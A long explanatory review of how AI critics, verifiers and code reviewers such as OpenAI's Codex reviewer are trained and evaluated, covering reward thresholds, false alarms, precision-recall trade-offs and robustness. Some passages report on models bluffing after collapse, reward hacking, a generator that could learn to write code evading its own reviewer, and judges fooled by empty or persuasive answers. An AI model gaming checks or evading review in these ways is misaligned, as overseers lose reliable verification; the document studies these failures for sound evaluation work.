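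### When a larger reward produces false alarms

Raising r too far can make a critic call correct programs buggy. At pr/b = 3, the Qwen model called 93% of buggy programs buggy but only 45% of correct programs correct, down from 80% before training. Phi's rate on correct programs fell from 74% to 52%. At their lowest, the rates on correct programs were 13% for Qwen and 30% for Phi.

The models never earned anything for these false alarms, since no counterexample can work on a correct program. The updates on buggy programs made BUGGY a more likely answer everywhere, including where it was wrong. On correct programs, the net push towards BUGGY has the sign of

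s′ × W_t(p̃r − b) − W_o × b.

Here s′ measures how far an update on a buggy program moves the verdict on correct programs, compared with an update on another correct program. The push becomes positive when p̃r/b exceeds 1 + W_o/(s′ × W_t).

For both models, the calculated upper limit is a pr/b of about 2.15–2.2, barely above the 2.1 at which bug reports start to rise from the first step. Almost no ratio would therefore make these models report more bugs from the start without also raising more false alarms. At a ratio of 2, both models approved correct programs about as often after training as before. The experiments are consistent with a limit between 2 and 3, but one run per model at each ratio is too few to locate it precisely.

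A larger share of BUGGY verdicts are false alarms when buggy programs are rare. On the balanced test set, about 78% of the Qwen model's BUGGY verdicts were right at a ratio of 2 and 63% at a ratio of 3. If only one program in ten had a bug, these figures would fall to about 28% and 16%. Running the counterexamples would expose the false alarms, but a user without a reference solution would have to work out what each call should return.

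At a ratio of 3, the model still called 98% of derivable goals derivable on the depth-2 logic task. A valid proof earned 1 instead of 0.6, which increased the incentive to answer "derivable" and put the predicted limit near 4. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who trained a model to be less sycophantic by rewarding correct true-or-false verdicts. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

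### Training generously, then cutting the payoff

A developer may want a modest r in the end but have a critic that would collapse if trained on it from the start. Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule for this case:

1. Train with the checker at a ratio above 1, so that the critic keeps making attempts and its success rate rises.
2. Measure the new success rate, p_t. Once p_t × r/b is above 1 for the lower r, cut the payoff to that level.

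They tested the schedule on the logic task. At depth 2, they trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, then cut r to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. By then the success rate had risen from 0.77 to 0.866, so the same r gave a ratio of 1.06. Throughout the next 100 steps, the model correctly identified 89–99% of underivable goals. Models trained with the lower r from the start had fallen to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

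When the lottery replaced the checker during the generous phase, the success rate stayed at about 0.76. After the cut, with the checker restored, the model fell to 29% before returning to 83%. So the generous phase avoided the dip only when it also improved the model's attempts. The second run recovered from a ratio of 0.93, which suggests the rule for when to cut may be stricter than necessary.

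The schedule made a bigger difference at depth 3. In the generous phase, the researchers rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the payoff at which the original model had a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, the success rate never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%, compared with 20–47% without the generous phase. However, all three runs started from the same generously trained model, which had already received 200 extra training steps.

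The researchers didn't try the schedule on code, where the upper limit would constrain it. A phase of high reward, at a ratio of 3, could teach the critic to raise false alarms before the reward fell.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every goal derivable may have lost the ability to tell derivable goals from the rest, or it may still distinguish them internally but no longer report the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained the probe on the depth-2 model before reinforcement learning, where the probe identified derivable goals with 99% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

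The probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. But training had raised the scores of the underivable goals, so with its original cutoff the probe now classified 55–98% of them as derivable. A new probe trained on each collapsed model's activations classified goals with about 98% accuracy, so training had not erased the difference between the two groups.

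The probe results support calling the collapse bluffing, in the sense that the model still represents a distinction that its output no longer reflects. They don't show that the model uses that distinction when it answers. They also come only from the logic task, so they don't establish that a collapsed code critic still represents which programs are buggy.

### How far the result reaches

The work is a preprint, and no independent group appears to have tested its threshold directly. Its models have 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Each code result comes from a single run, and every buggy program differs from a correct one in one place. The results could differ for larger critics, longer training or bugs spread across several files.

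Two related papers offer some indirect support. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for taking a safe fallback when it was unlikely to succeed, and found that adding this reward alone makes training brittle. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, the team also observed that a useful policy can emerge when the fallback reward is lower than the model's success rate. If the reward for success is 1, that is the same condition as pr > b. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which Bottman and Oblomkov also cite, used the direction of the first updates to predict whether audits would suppress reward hacking, and was right in 33 of 39 runs.

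The reward is also harsher than most developers would choose, because every approval of a buggy program earns b. If tests caught most buggy programs and approving those earned nothing, an approval of a buggy program would earn, on average, b times the share of bugs that the tests miss. A smaller r could then be enough to favour looking for the bug.

### A larger critic whose approvals are checked

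Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter critic called Arbiter to judge competition programs. Arbiter can run code but can't see the official tests. In training, approving a program earns 1 if the official tests accept it and nothing if they don't. For a faulty program, the rewards add up as follows:

- 0.05 for rejecting it
- 0.05 for code that generates a test input, and 0.10 more if the input is legal
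- 0.75 if the input makes the program fail
- 0.05 for naming the type of failure

A critic earns an extra 0.10 for finding a valid counterexample to a program that passed the official tests, so it can be rewarded for finding an error even when the program was labelled correct.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for its verdict alone. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model drifted towards rejection, the majority verdict. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on validation programs stayed at 56–58% even as its training reward rose.

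Training with the full reward raised the share of faulty programs that Arbiter could break from 40.61% to 62.67%. On a test set with both accepted and faulty programs, its verdict accuracy rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. The reward doesn't score the written diagnosis, but whether a counterexample worked was a reasonable guide to the diagnosis's quality. Deng and colleagues had programmers audit 400 diagnoses. Excluding programs that didn't compile, counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones.

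Even when approvals are checked, the reward can still favor guessing. Suppose the critic estimates that a program has a 30% chance of being correct and that, if the program is faulty, the critic's test input has only a 10% chance of breaking it. The expected reward is 0.30 for approving and 0.7 × (0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80), or about 0.20, for rejecting with a legal input. Approving therefore has the higher expected reward even though the program is probably wrong.

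Deng and colleagues tried to discourage the critic from approving faulty programs by adding a penalty of 0.5 when it did. On the harder test programs, the critic's approvals were right more often (80.98%, up from 77.78%), but it approved a smaller share of the correct programs (62.86%, down from 76.67%). They left the penalty out of the final version, noting that when the critic is choosing among candidates, a wrong rejection can discard a correct program.

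## OpenAI's Codex reviewer: choosing fewer false alarms over more bugs found

Developers who get too many false alarms from a critic can stop reading its comments. With this in mind, OpenAI trained a code reviewer to comment on pull requests as part of GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that safeguards often fail because people find them too slow or noisy to use. They therefore gave up some recall for higher precision, and raised recall only as far as they could without making the comments less reliable.

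The same concern shaped a later OpenAI tool that approves or blocks a coding agent's riskier actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the tool approves about 99% of the requests it receives and blocks 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximise

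P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Someone has to spend time checking every comment, right or wrong. A false alarm can also do damage, for example if a developer "repairs" code that was already correct.

Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost saved, V the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth making if pS − V − (1 − p)F is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the threshold is

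p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Here are some illustrative costs in minutes:

| Saved if the bug is real | Spent checking | Lost to a false alarm | Comment if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 60 | 5 | 40 | 45% |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | Never |

A reviewer should report a possible serious bug even when the report is probably wrong, but it should be fairly sure before reporting a minor one. It also needs to be surer if false alarms make developers ignore later reports, which is one way the loss from each false alarm could grow from 10 minutes to 40. In the last row, even a correct report wastes time, and OpenAI's example is a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

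The rule works only if the reviewer's confidence is accurate. If it is 80% sure of its 10-minute bugs but right only half the time, each comment takes, on average, 5 minutes more of the developer's time than it saves. Checking a comment can also take much longer than 5 minutes. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong and realized were right only after investigating for an hour. Trębacz and colleagues call the balance they chose an "opinionated guess".

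### What the repository, execution and training added

Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the diff, the lines that a pull request adds or removes, sometimes with a little surrounding code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example of what this can miss. A developer tidying up code renames a notification from "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done". The program still compiles and the changed line shows no sign of a problem, but Codex Cloud, another part of the product, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification.

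OpenAI compared code reviewers by asking experienced engineers to rate the reviewers' comments on recent commits to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the diff and a default prompt, made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. It could already find serious bugs but was poor at judging which possible bugs to report.

GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Repository access lets a reviewer look up how other files use a function. Running code lets it test a suspected bug, for instance by calling the function with an empty list, and drop the comment if nothing breaks. Trębacz and colleagues report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

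Dedicated training mainly improved which comments the model chose to make. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely than GPT-5's to be incorrect or unimportant. In a later comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5. OpenAI mentions special scaffolding and repository access in that comparison but doesn't make clear whether both models had them, so training may not explain the whole difference.

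The engineers' ratings are uncertain. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain, which was one reason to test the reviewer in everyday use.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Developers can change the balance between precision and recall by giving the reviewer different instructions in plain English. OpenAI tested instructions ranging from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to "share as many ...". CriticGPT used a length modifier instead, with a similar effect.

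Suppose a reviewer has five suspicions about a pull request, and they have a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 15% chance of being right. On average, 2.55 of them are real bugs. A stricter instruction raises the confidence needed for a comment:

| Report suspicions above | Comments | Real bugs reported, on average | Precision | Share of the 2.55 bugs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
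| 40% | 3 | 2.1 | 70% | 82% |
| 21% | 4 | 2.4 | 60% | 94% |

No instruction of this kind improves both precision and recall, but better context or training can, because it raises the reviewer's confidence in real bugs and lowers its confidence in imagined ones.

Developers can also use instructions to give the reviewer context that the code lacks. In July 2026, OpenAI added support for custom review rules in AGENTS.md, a repository file of guidance for coding agents. Developers can use a rule to tell the reviewer to preserve the name of the notification in Srikanth's example. On a test suite of known rule violations and safe counterexamples, reviewers with such rules reported 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% for the baseline.

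These percentages measure recall on violations of written rules, not on bugs in general. Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate, although the tests also included changes that the reviewer should have left alone. He warns that broad instructions "could easily create noise" and recommends a few narrow rules, each stating what developers should do instead, such as keeping the old name or adding a compatible new event.

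### Why a training reward needs the opposite setting

OpenAI also uses automated checks to reward models for writing good code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they also flag more correct code, because no developer has to read the false alarms. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the author intended. A reviewer of real pull requests often has only an incomplete specification and may flag a deliberate choice as a bug.

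A checker that provides a better training reward can be a worse reviewer. In this invented example, two checkers review 100 programs, 20 of which are wrong. The last row assumes that a real bug wastes 15 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10.

| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs flagged | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct programs flagged | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
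| Precision of its flags | 54% | 75% |
| Correct programs accepted minus wrong programs accepted | 80% − 5% = 75 points | 95% − 40% = 55 points |
| Net time saved for developers | −50 minutes | +60 minutes |

A reward of 1 for programs the strict checker accepts and 0 for the rest favours correct programs by a wider margin, but the same checker wastes developers' time when used as a reviewer.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, derive that margin for a simplified case. Their system judges whether an agent has completed a task on a phone or computer by tapping, clicking and typing. Let q be the probability that the agent succeeds, ρ the share of successes the judge accepts, and α the share of failures it accepts. The average reward is

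qρ + (1 − q)α = α + (ρ − α)q.

Raising q by one point therefore raises the average reward by ρ − α points. If the judge accepts failures as often as successes, the agent gains nothing by succeeding. A stricter judge gives a stronger signal if the share of failures it accepts falls by more than the share of successes it accepts. But a judge that accepts very few successes leaves the agent with little to learn from.

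This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt succeeded. If the judge regularly faults correct code written in a particular style, the generator will learn to avoid that style. Trębacz and colleagues worry about a similar effect if developers use one verifier both to train the generator and to review code for users, because the generator may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that is harder to review. They therefore train the user-facing reviewer as a separate task.

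### The same preference under another name

Li and colleagues, like OpenAI, want a training reward that rarely accepts wrong work. They say it should favour precision over recall, which sounds like the opposite of OpenAI's advice because the two groups count different things as positives. In *OS-Themis*, a positive verdict means that the agent succeeded, so high precision means that few failures pass as successes. For a bug-finding critic, a positive verdict is a reported error, so letting few errors pass means high recall.

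In *OS-Themis*, one model chooses the important steps in an agent's attempt and another checks them. A third, the Reviewer, looks for missing or weak evidence, and a fourth gives the final verdict. Li and colleagues tested the system with and without the Reviewer on 700 successful attempts and 709 failures. Converting their results to count failures as the positive class gives these approximate figures:

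| | Without the Reviewer | With the Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on successes | 85.7% | 92.8% |
| Recall on successes | 88.4% | 82.3% |
| Precision on failures | 88% | 84% |
| Recall on failures | 85% | 94% |
| ρ − α | 0.74 | 0.76 |

With the Reviewer, the system accepted about 45 failures, down from 103, but rejected about 124 successes, up from 81. The margin that matters in the paper's derivation rose only slightly, so the large gain in precision overstates the improvement in the reward.

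Training with *OS-Themis* raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 47.6% to 54.7%. Training with ZeroGUI, another judge built on the same large model, raised it to 51.7%. But ZeroGUI had both lower precision and lower recall on the 1,409 test attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that favouring precision caused the larger gain.

### What the deployment figures measure

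By December 2025, the Codex reviewer was checking every pull request inside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues published these figures that month:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written wholly by Codex that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those pull requests that led to a code change | 46% |
| Comments on human-written pull requests that led to a code change | 53% |
| Reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |
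| External pull requests handled each day, as of October 2025 | Over 100,000 |

These are the company's figures for its own product. The share of comments that led to a change is also only a rough guide to precision, because an author may make a suggested change that wasn't needed or reject a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did.

The figures are even less informative about missed bugs. Of 1,000 pull requests written by Codex, about 640 would receive no comment. The share of comments that led to changes would be 46% whether those 640 contained five serious bugs or two hundred. Raising the threshold for commenting could increase this share while leaving more bugs unreported. If authors act on 50 of one reviewer's 100 comments and 16 of another's 20, the second has the better rate (80% against 50%) but prompts fewer than a third as many changes.

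A high threshold also makes a clean review less reassuring. At a threshold of 75%, a reviewer would not report a bug it rated 70% likely. Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer for verification. OpenAI reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. This would be better evidence that bugs weren't getting through, but OpenAI gives no number.

To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues collected issues in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. They varied how much reasoning GPT-5.1-Codex could do while reviewing that code. The model found a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate.

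However, recall was lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the reasoning budget shrank. A review with a small reasoning budget may therefore be least reliable on the code that agents produce in the greatest volume. The test also leaves out any bug that the earlier model missed or that people failed to recognise, so its recall figures are probably too high. Nor could the test be used to check whether new issues found with extra reasoning were real.

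Engineers at Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, ran Codex on past pull requests that had contributed to incidents. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), they judged that its feedback would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents, or more than ten cases. These changes had already passed Datadog's existing checks, so catching even a fifth of them would be useful. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the feedback, which may have made it seem more persuasive than it would have before the incidents.

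### Evidence from public repositories

In a later independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found that people had marked 54.8% of 2,267 Codex comments as resolved in popular Python projects on GitHub. The rate was 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot.

The lower rate doesn't show that Codex was less precise, because the tools comment on different things. Functional defects made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18.1% of Copilot's, which often concerned documentation or alternative ways of writing the code. Whether a comment was marked as resolved also doesn't prove whether it was right. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments from the three tools. In 114 the developer had accepted the advice anyway, in 112 the code was intentional, and in 63 the comment was factually wrong or a false alarm.

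The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it could learn to write code that evades its own review. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs of this but say they have no clean way to measure it. The lower rate of changes on Codex-written code could reflect weaker reviews, differences in the pull requests, or differences in how carefully their authors respond.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found that Codex made an average of 0.89 comments per pull request on those written by Codex and 0.91 on those by other agents. It therefore doesn't appear to withhold comments on its own work. But it could still miss many more bugs in one group than in the other, and the researchers had no record of the actual defects. They propose planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the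 code's author with reviewers that don't.

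## Do trained critics hold up on unfamiliar and confident wrong answers?

A critic that does well on held-out examples from its own training set may do worse on the answers its users bring it. Those answers can differ from the training data in four ways:

- They may concern a new subject.
- They may come from a new or stronger generator.
- They may contain natural errors, when the critic practised on planted ones.
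- They may sound more assured or persuasive.

Many tests change several of these factors at once, which makes the results hard to interpret. For example, the Codex reviewer's lower recall on code written by Codex could come from harder bugs, an unfamiliar style, or blind spots that the reviewer shares with the author.

Much of the evidence also comes from prompted critics, which are general-purpose models told to look for errors but not specially trained to do so. Their results help explain what makes an error hard to see, but training might remove their weaknesses or make them worse.

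### A new subject

The results for trained critics are mixed. CriticGPT was trained on Python, yet when tested on other kinds of request, it found serious problems in answers that raters had called flawless. Verifiers trained on grade-school maths problems also helped to select solutions to harder ones. But Xi and colleagues' two-stage critic, trained on mathematics, correctly judged fewer than half of the answers to a set of questions that included physics and finance. None of these tests gives separate figures for a critic's recall and false alarms on a subject far from its training.

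*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* gives both rates, but for a critic that was prompted rather than trained. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote general programs, which were short Python functions, and scientific programs, which were single steps of research calculations in 16 fields. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from a different company, reviewed each program eight times. A program counted as flagged if any of the eight reviews reported a fault serious enough to block it. Hidden tests were used to determine which programs were defective.

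| Programs and task description | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General code | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, introduced by the whole research problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific code, introduced by the single step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The last two rows use the same scientific programs. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, the reviewer sometimes objected to correct code because that one step didn't solve all of it. Describing the task more precisely nearly halved the false alarms but also lowered recall somewhat. So on unfamiliar material, a critic may misjudge what the answer was supposed to do, and a developer can correct that without any training.

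The first row isn't directly comparable with the others. The defective general programs had all passed a set of visible tests, so their bugs were subtler. A separate expert audit of the scientific tasks found contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the scientific programs labeled defective may have been correct.

On general code, a single reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings caught 30%. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if each had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each bug. Pooling twenty readings by three families of models raised recall to 48.2% but also flagged 36.0% of the correct programs. All three families missed 57 defective programs. Two model raters judged that in 44 of these, the specification didn't settle what the program should do in the case the hidden test checked. More careful reading can't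 reveal such a bug, because the specification lacks the necessary information.

How much checking can help also depends on the subject. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used prompted models to check each other's answers on nine tasks. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual recall. A completed Sudoku can be checked using only the rules, while checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

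Unfamiliar notation can cause false alarms even when the reasoning is simple. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), prompted models checked proofs written in a sparse formal language. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the 53 flawed proofs.

### A stronger generator, or one that resembles the critic

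*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest warning about stronger generators. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. The errors all arose naturally as the models tried to solve the problems.

The study includes process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. They give no reasons for their scores, so they are verifiers rather than critics. The best known of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench for finding the first wrong step, but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* by the same measure.

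When it judged single steps, its accuracy on right and wrong steps had an average of 55.8% and a harmonic mean of 35.5%. This means it judged about 90% of one kind of step correctly and 22% of the other. Pandit and colleagues report that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct, so the 22% is probably the share of wrong steps it caught.

The generators are only part of the reason for the drop from 78.3 to 37.3. The problems are also harder, and most ask for a proof instead of a single answer. The marking is stricter than a process reward model's usual training target, which is whether a step could still lead to the right answer. *Hard2Verify* counts a step as wrong if it lacks sufficient justification or builds on an earlier mistake. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equality held in general but had proved it only for a single input, and a prompted 36-billion-parameter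 verifier accepted the step.

Prompted critics also varied widely. GPT-5 scored 69.7 for finding the first error, while Llama-3.3-70B, which had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5. Letting a verifier reason for longer helped, with gpt-oss-120b's score on single steps rising from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference.

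*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the generator's effect more carefully, again with prompted verifiers only. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and each then judged the others' answers. To measure how often verifiers reject wrong answers, the researchers used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so that strong and weak generators were compared on the same problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of right answers, and somewhat more when the generator was strong.

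Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models' answers contain contradictions or other visible errors. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the missed case is the only error for the verifier to catch.

This can cancel much of the benefit of a better generator. Suppose the weaker model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and the stronger one gets 15 wrong. At the two rejection rates above, about 13 of the weaker model's wrong answers would pass the check and reach the user, compared with about 12 of the stronger model's.

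Harder problems instead made verifiers reject more correct answers, but did not consistently change how many wrong ones they caught. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one given. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

Models also judge answers more leniently when the answers resemble their own. Lu and colleagues compared how verifiers checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from unrelated models. Verifier gain was smallest for a model's own answers and largest for those of unrelated models. Even among unrelated models, a verifier accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled its own.

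Filtering a solver's answers improves accuracy less when the verifier accepts more of the wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, a solver is right 60% of the time, and both the solver and an unrelated verifier accept 90% of its right answers when checking them. If the unrelated verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the solver checks its own work and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 9 points.

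Lu and colleagues found that training models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from unrelated models. In the two Qwen families they examined, this training included GRPO. Self-checking brought only a small gain, though part of the reason may be harmless. Qwen3 models already showed signs of checking themselves in 96% of their solutions, so a further check had less to add.

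The audit of scientific code found a similar pattern. When the task was described as a single step, Claude Haiku flagged about 26% of its own defective programs and 18% of its correct ones, compared with 73% and 36% for the reviewer from another company. The two reviewers also differ in ability, so self-review may not explain the whole gap. Self-review matters for trained critics because developers often start the critic and the generator from the same model, but neither study trained its verifiers to find errors.

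Answers written by people are another unfamiliar kind of input. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a prompted model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants who graded student proofs. The two groups of assistants agreed on 86.7% of their ratings of solution quality, while the model agreed with the graduates on 67.3%. The model often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. Such criticism affects a student much as a false alarm does.

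### Natural errors instead of planted ones

Training on planted errors helped both CriticGPT and Self-Play Critic judge natural errors, although Self-Play Critic then caught fewer errors in long chains of reasoning.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in olympiad proofs. Their annotators started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and damaged particular parts of the argument so that it would lose a chosen number of points, producing 48 solutions graded from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions, and their grades were within one point of each other on 85%. The experts agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with them.

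The team then automated the planting of errors. A model corrupts a proof to fit a target grade, criticises its own attempt, and revises until several critiques in a row accept the result. In an audit of 50 of these proofs, about 83% had an intended grade within one point of the experts' grade. Ospanov and colleagues report that fine-tuning on such proofs brought models' grades closer to those of experts. This supports training on planted errors. But their hand-made test set also contains planted errors and shares a source of problems with the training set, so we can't judge from it how well the skill transfers to errors a model makes while trying to be right.

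Natural errors are harder to use in a test because nobody knows where all of them are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses errors that researchers later corrected in their own papers. A verifier gets credit if it points to one of these errors. An objection elsewhere may identify a real error that the researchers never noticed, so the number of unmatched objections is an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

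Planting errors avoids this problem only when measuring recall, because the rest of the text may contain mistakes that nobody planted. A fair comparison of planted and natural errors would need errors of similar severity, in similar answers by the same generator. CriticGPT's two test sets weren't matched in this way.

### A more assured or persuasive style

Testing whether confident wording misleads a critic requires two versions of each solution, one hedged ("this probably gives 24") and one confident ("this clearly gives 24"). Both should have the same steps, errors and length, and someone must check that the rewriting hasn't fixed or added a mistake. Comparing answers that a model happened to write confidently with those it wrote hesitantly wouldn't be enough, because the two groups may contain different mistakes.

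The test also needs right solutions. Here is an invented result:

| Wording | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Assured | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |

Looking only at the wrong answers, one would conclude that confident wording had blinded the critic to many errors. But it also flags far fewer right answers. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime"), from signal detection theory, separates the two effects:

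d′ = z(share of wrong answers flagged) − z(share of right answers flagged),

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. For hedged answers, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. For assured ones it is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64.

The formula assumes that a critic gives each answer a level of suspicion and flags those above a threshold. Wrong answers tend to get higher levels than right ones, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. That distance has hardly changed in the example because confident wording has lowered the critic's suspicion of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. The critic therefore flags fewer answers but tells right from wrong about as well as before.

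If the critic's threshold for confident answers were lowered until it again flagged 20% of the right ones, it would catch about 79% of the wrong ones. A different critic might flag 50% of the confident wrong answers and still flag 20% of the right ones. Its d′ has fallen to 0.84, so it would have to flag half of the right answers to catch 80% of the wrong ones. This critic can't detect many of the errors, and it needs training on errors of that kind, more time to reason, or a tool such as one that runs the code.

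Lowering the lenient critic's threshold for every answer would be a poor fix, because the hedged answers don't need it. A threshold low enough to restore a 20% false-alarm rate on assured answers would raise the rate on hedged answers from 20% to about 48%. A developer could instead have another model rewrite every answer in neutral wording before the critic reads it, or train the critic on the assured and hedged versions of each solution with the same label.

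No one appears to have published this paired test for a critic trained to find errors. The closest experiment is in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which added expressions of certainty and doubt to answers and had five prompted models judge them. The wording affected every judge, though it affected the more capable ones less. When judges compared two responses to an instruction, they preferred neutral wording to wording that expressed more certainty. This is weak evidence about trained critics, since these judges were only prompted. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from deciding whether one contains an error, and it can't show whether a judge has become more or less lenient.

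The prover-verifier game is better evidence that persuasive wrong solutions can fool a trained verifier. But its sneaky prover could produce subtler errors as well as more convincing writing, so the game doesn't show which one fooled the verifier. The same uncertainty applies to the coherent mistakes of strong generators.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a fix for a related weakness. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, they found that many model judges would accept responses that looked like solutions but had no content, even when the judges were given the correct answer. For the fix, they started with 160,000 judged answers that an earlier group had used to train a judge. For 20,000 of these, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution and kept only its first sentence, which typically restates the task. They labelled these fragments as wrong and trained Qwen models with 7 and 32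 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

The smaller judge then accepted almost none of the empty responses in the tests, which had not appeared in training. The larger judge still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on one set of general questions. Adding so many negative examples could have made the judges reject too many answers, so Zhao and colleagues compared the smaller judge's verdicts with people's on 500 ordinary answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1.

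This repair would need more care for confident wrong solutions. A judge can safely learn to reject anything that looks like an empty response, because empty responses are always wrong, but a confident solution may be right. If every confident solution in the added data were wrong, the critic could learn to reject confident wording, which would increase its false alarms.

### Leniency in tests of proof verifiers

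Independent tests of trained proof verifiers are scarce. Shao and colleagues describe DeepSeek's verifier as accurate and faithful, but no other group appears to have published its error rates on proofs by unrelated models. Kong and colleagues tested their trained verifier on held-out proofs from their own project. Their larger test of prompted models, on natural proofs that experts had marked, is a useful comparison. The last column here shows d′ calculated from that test's results.

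| Prompted model | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.42 |
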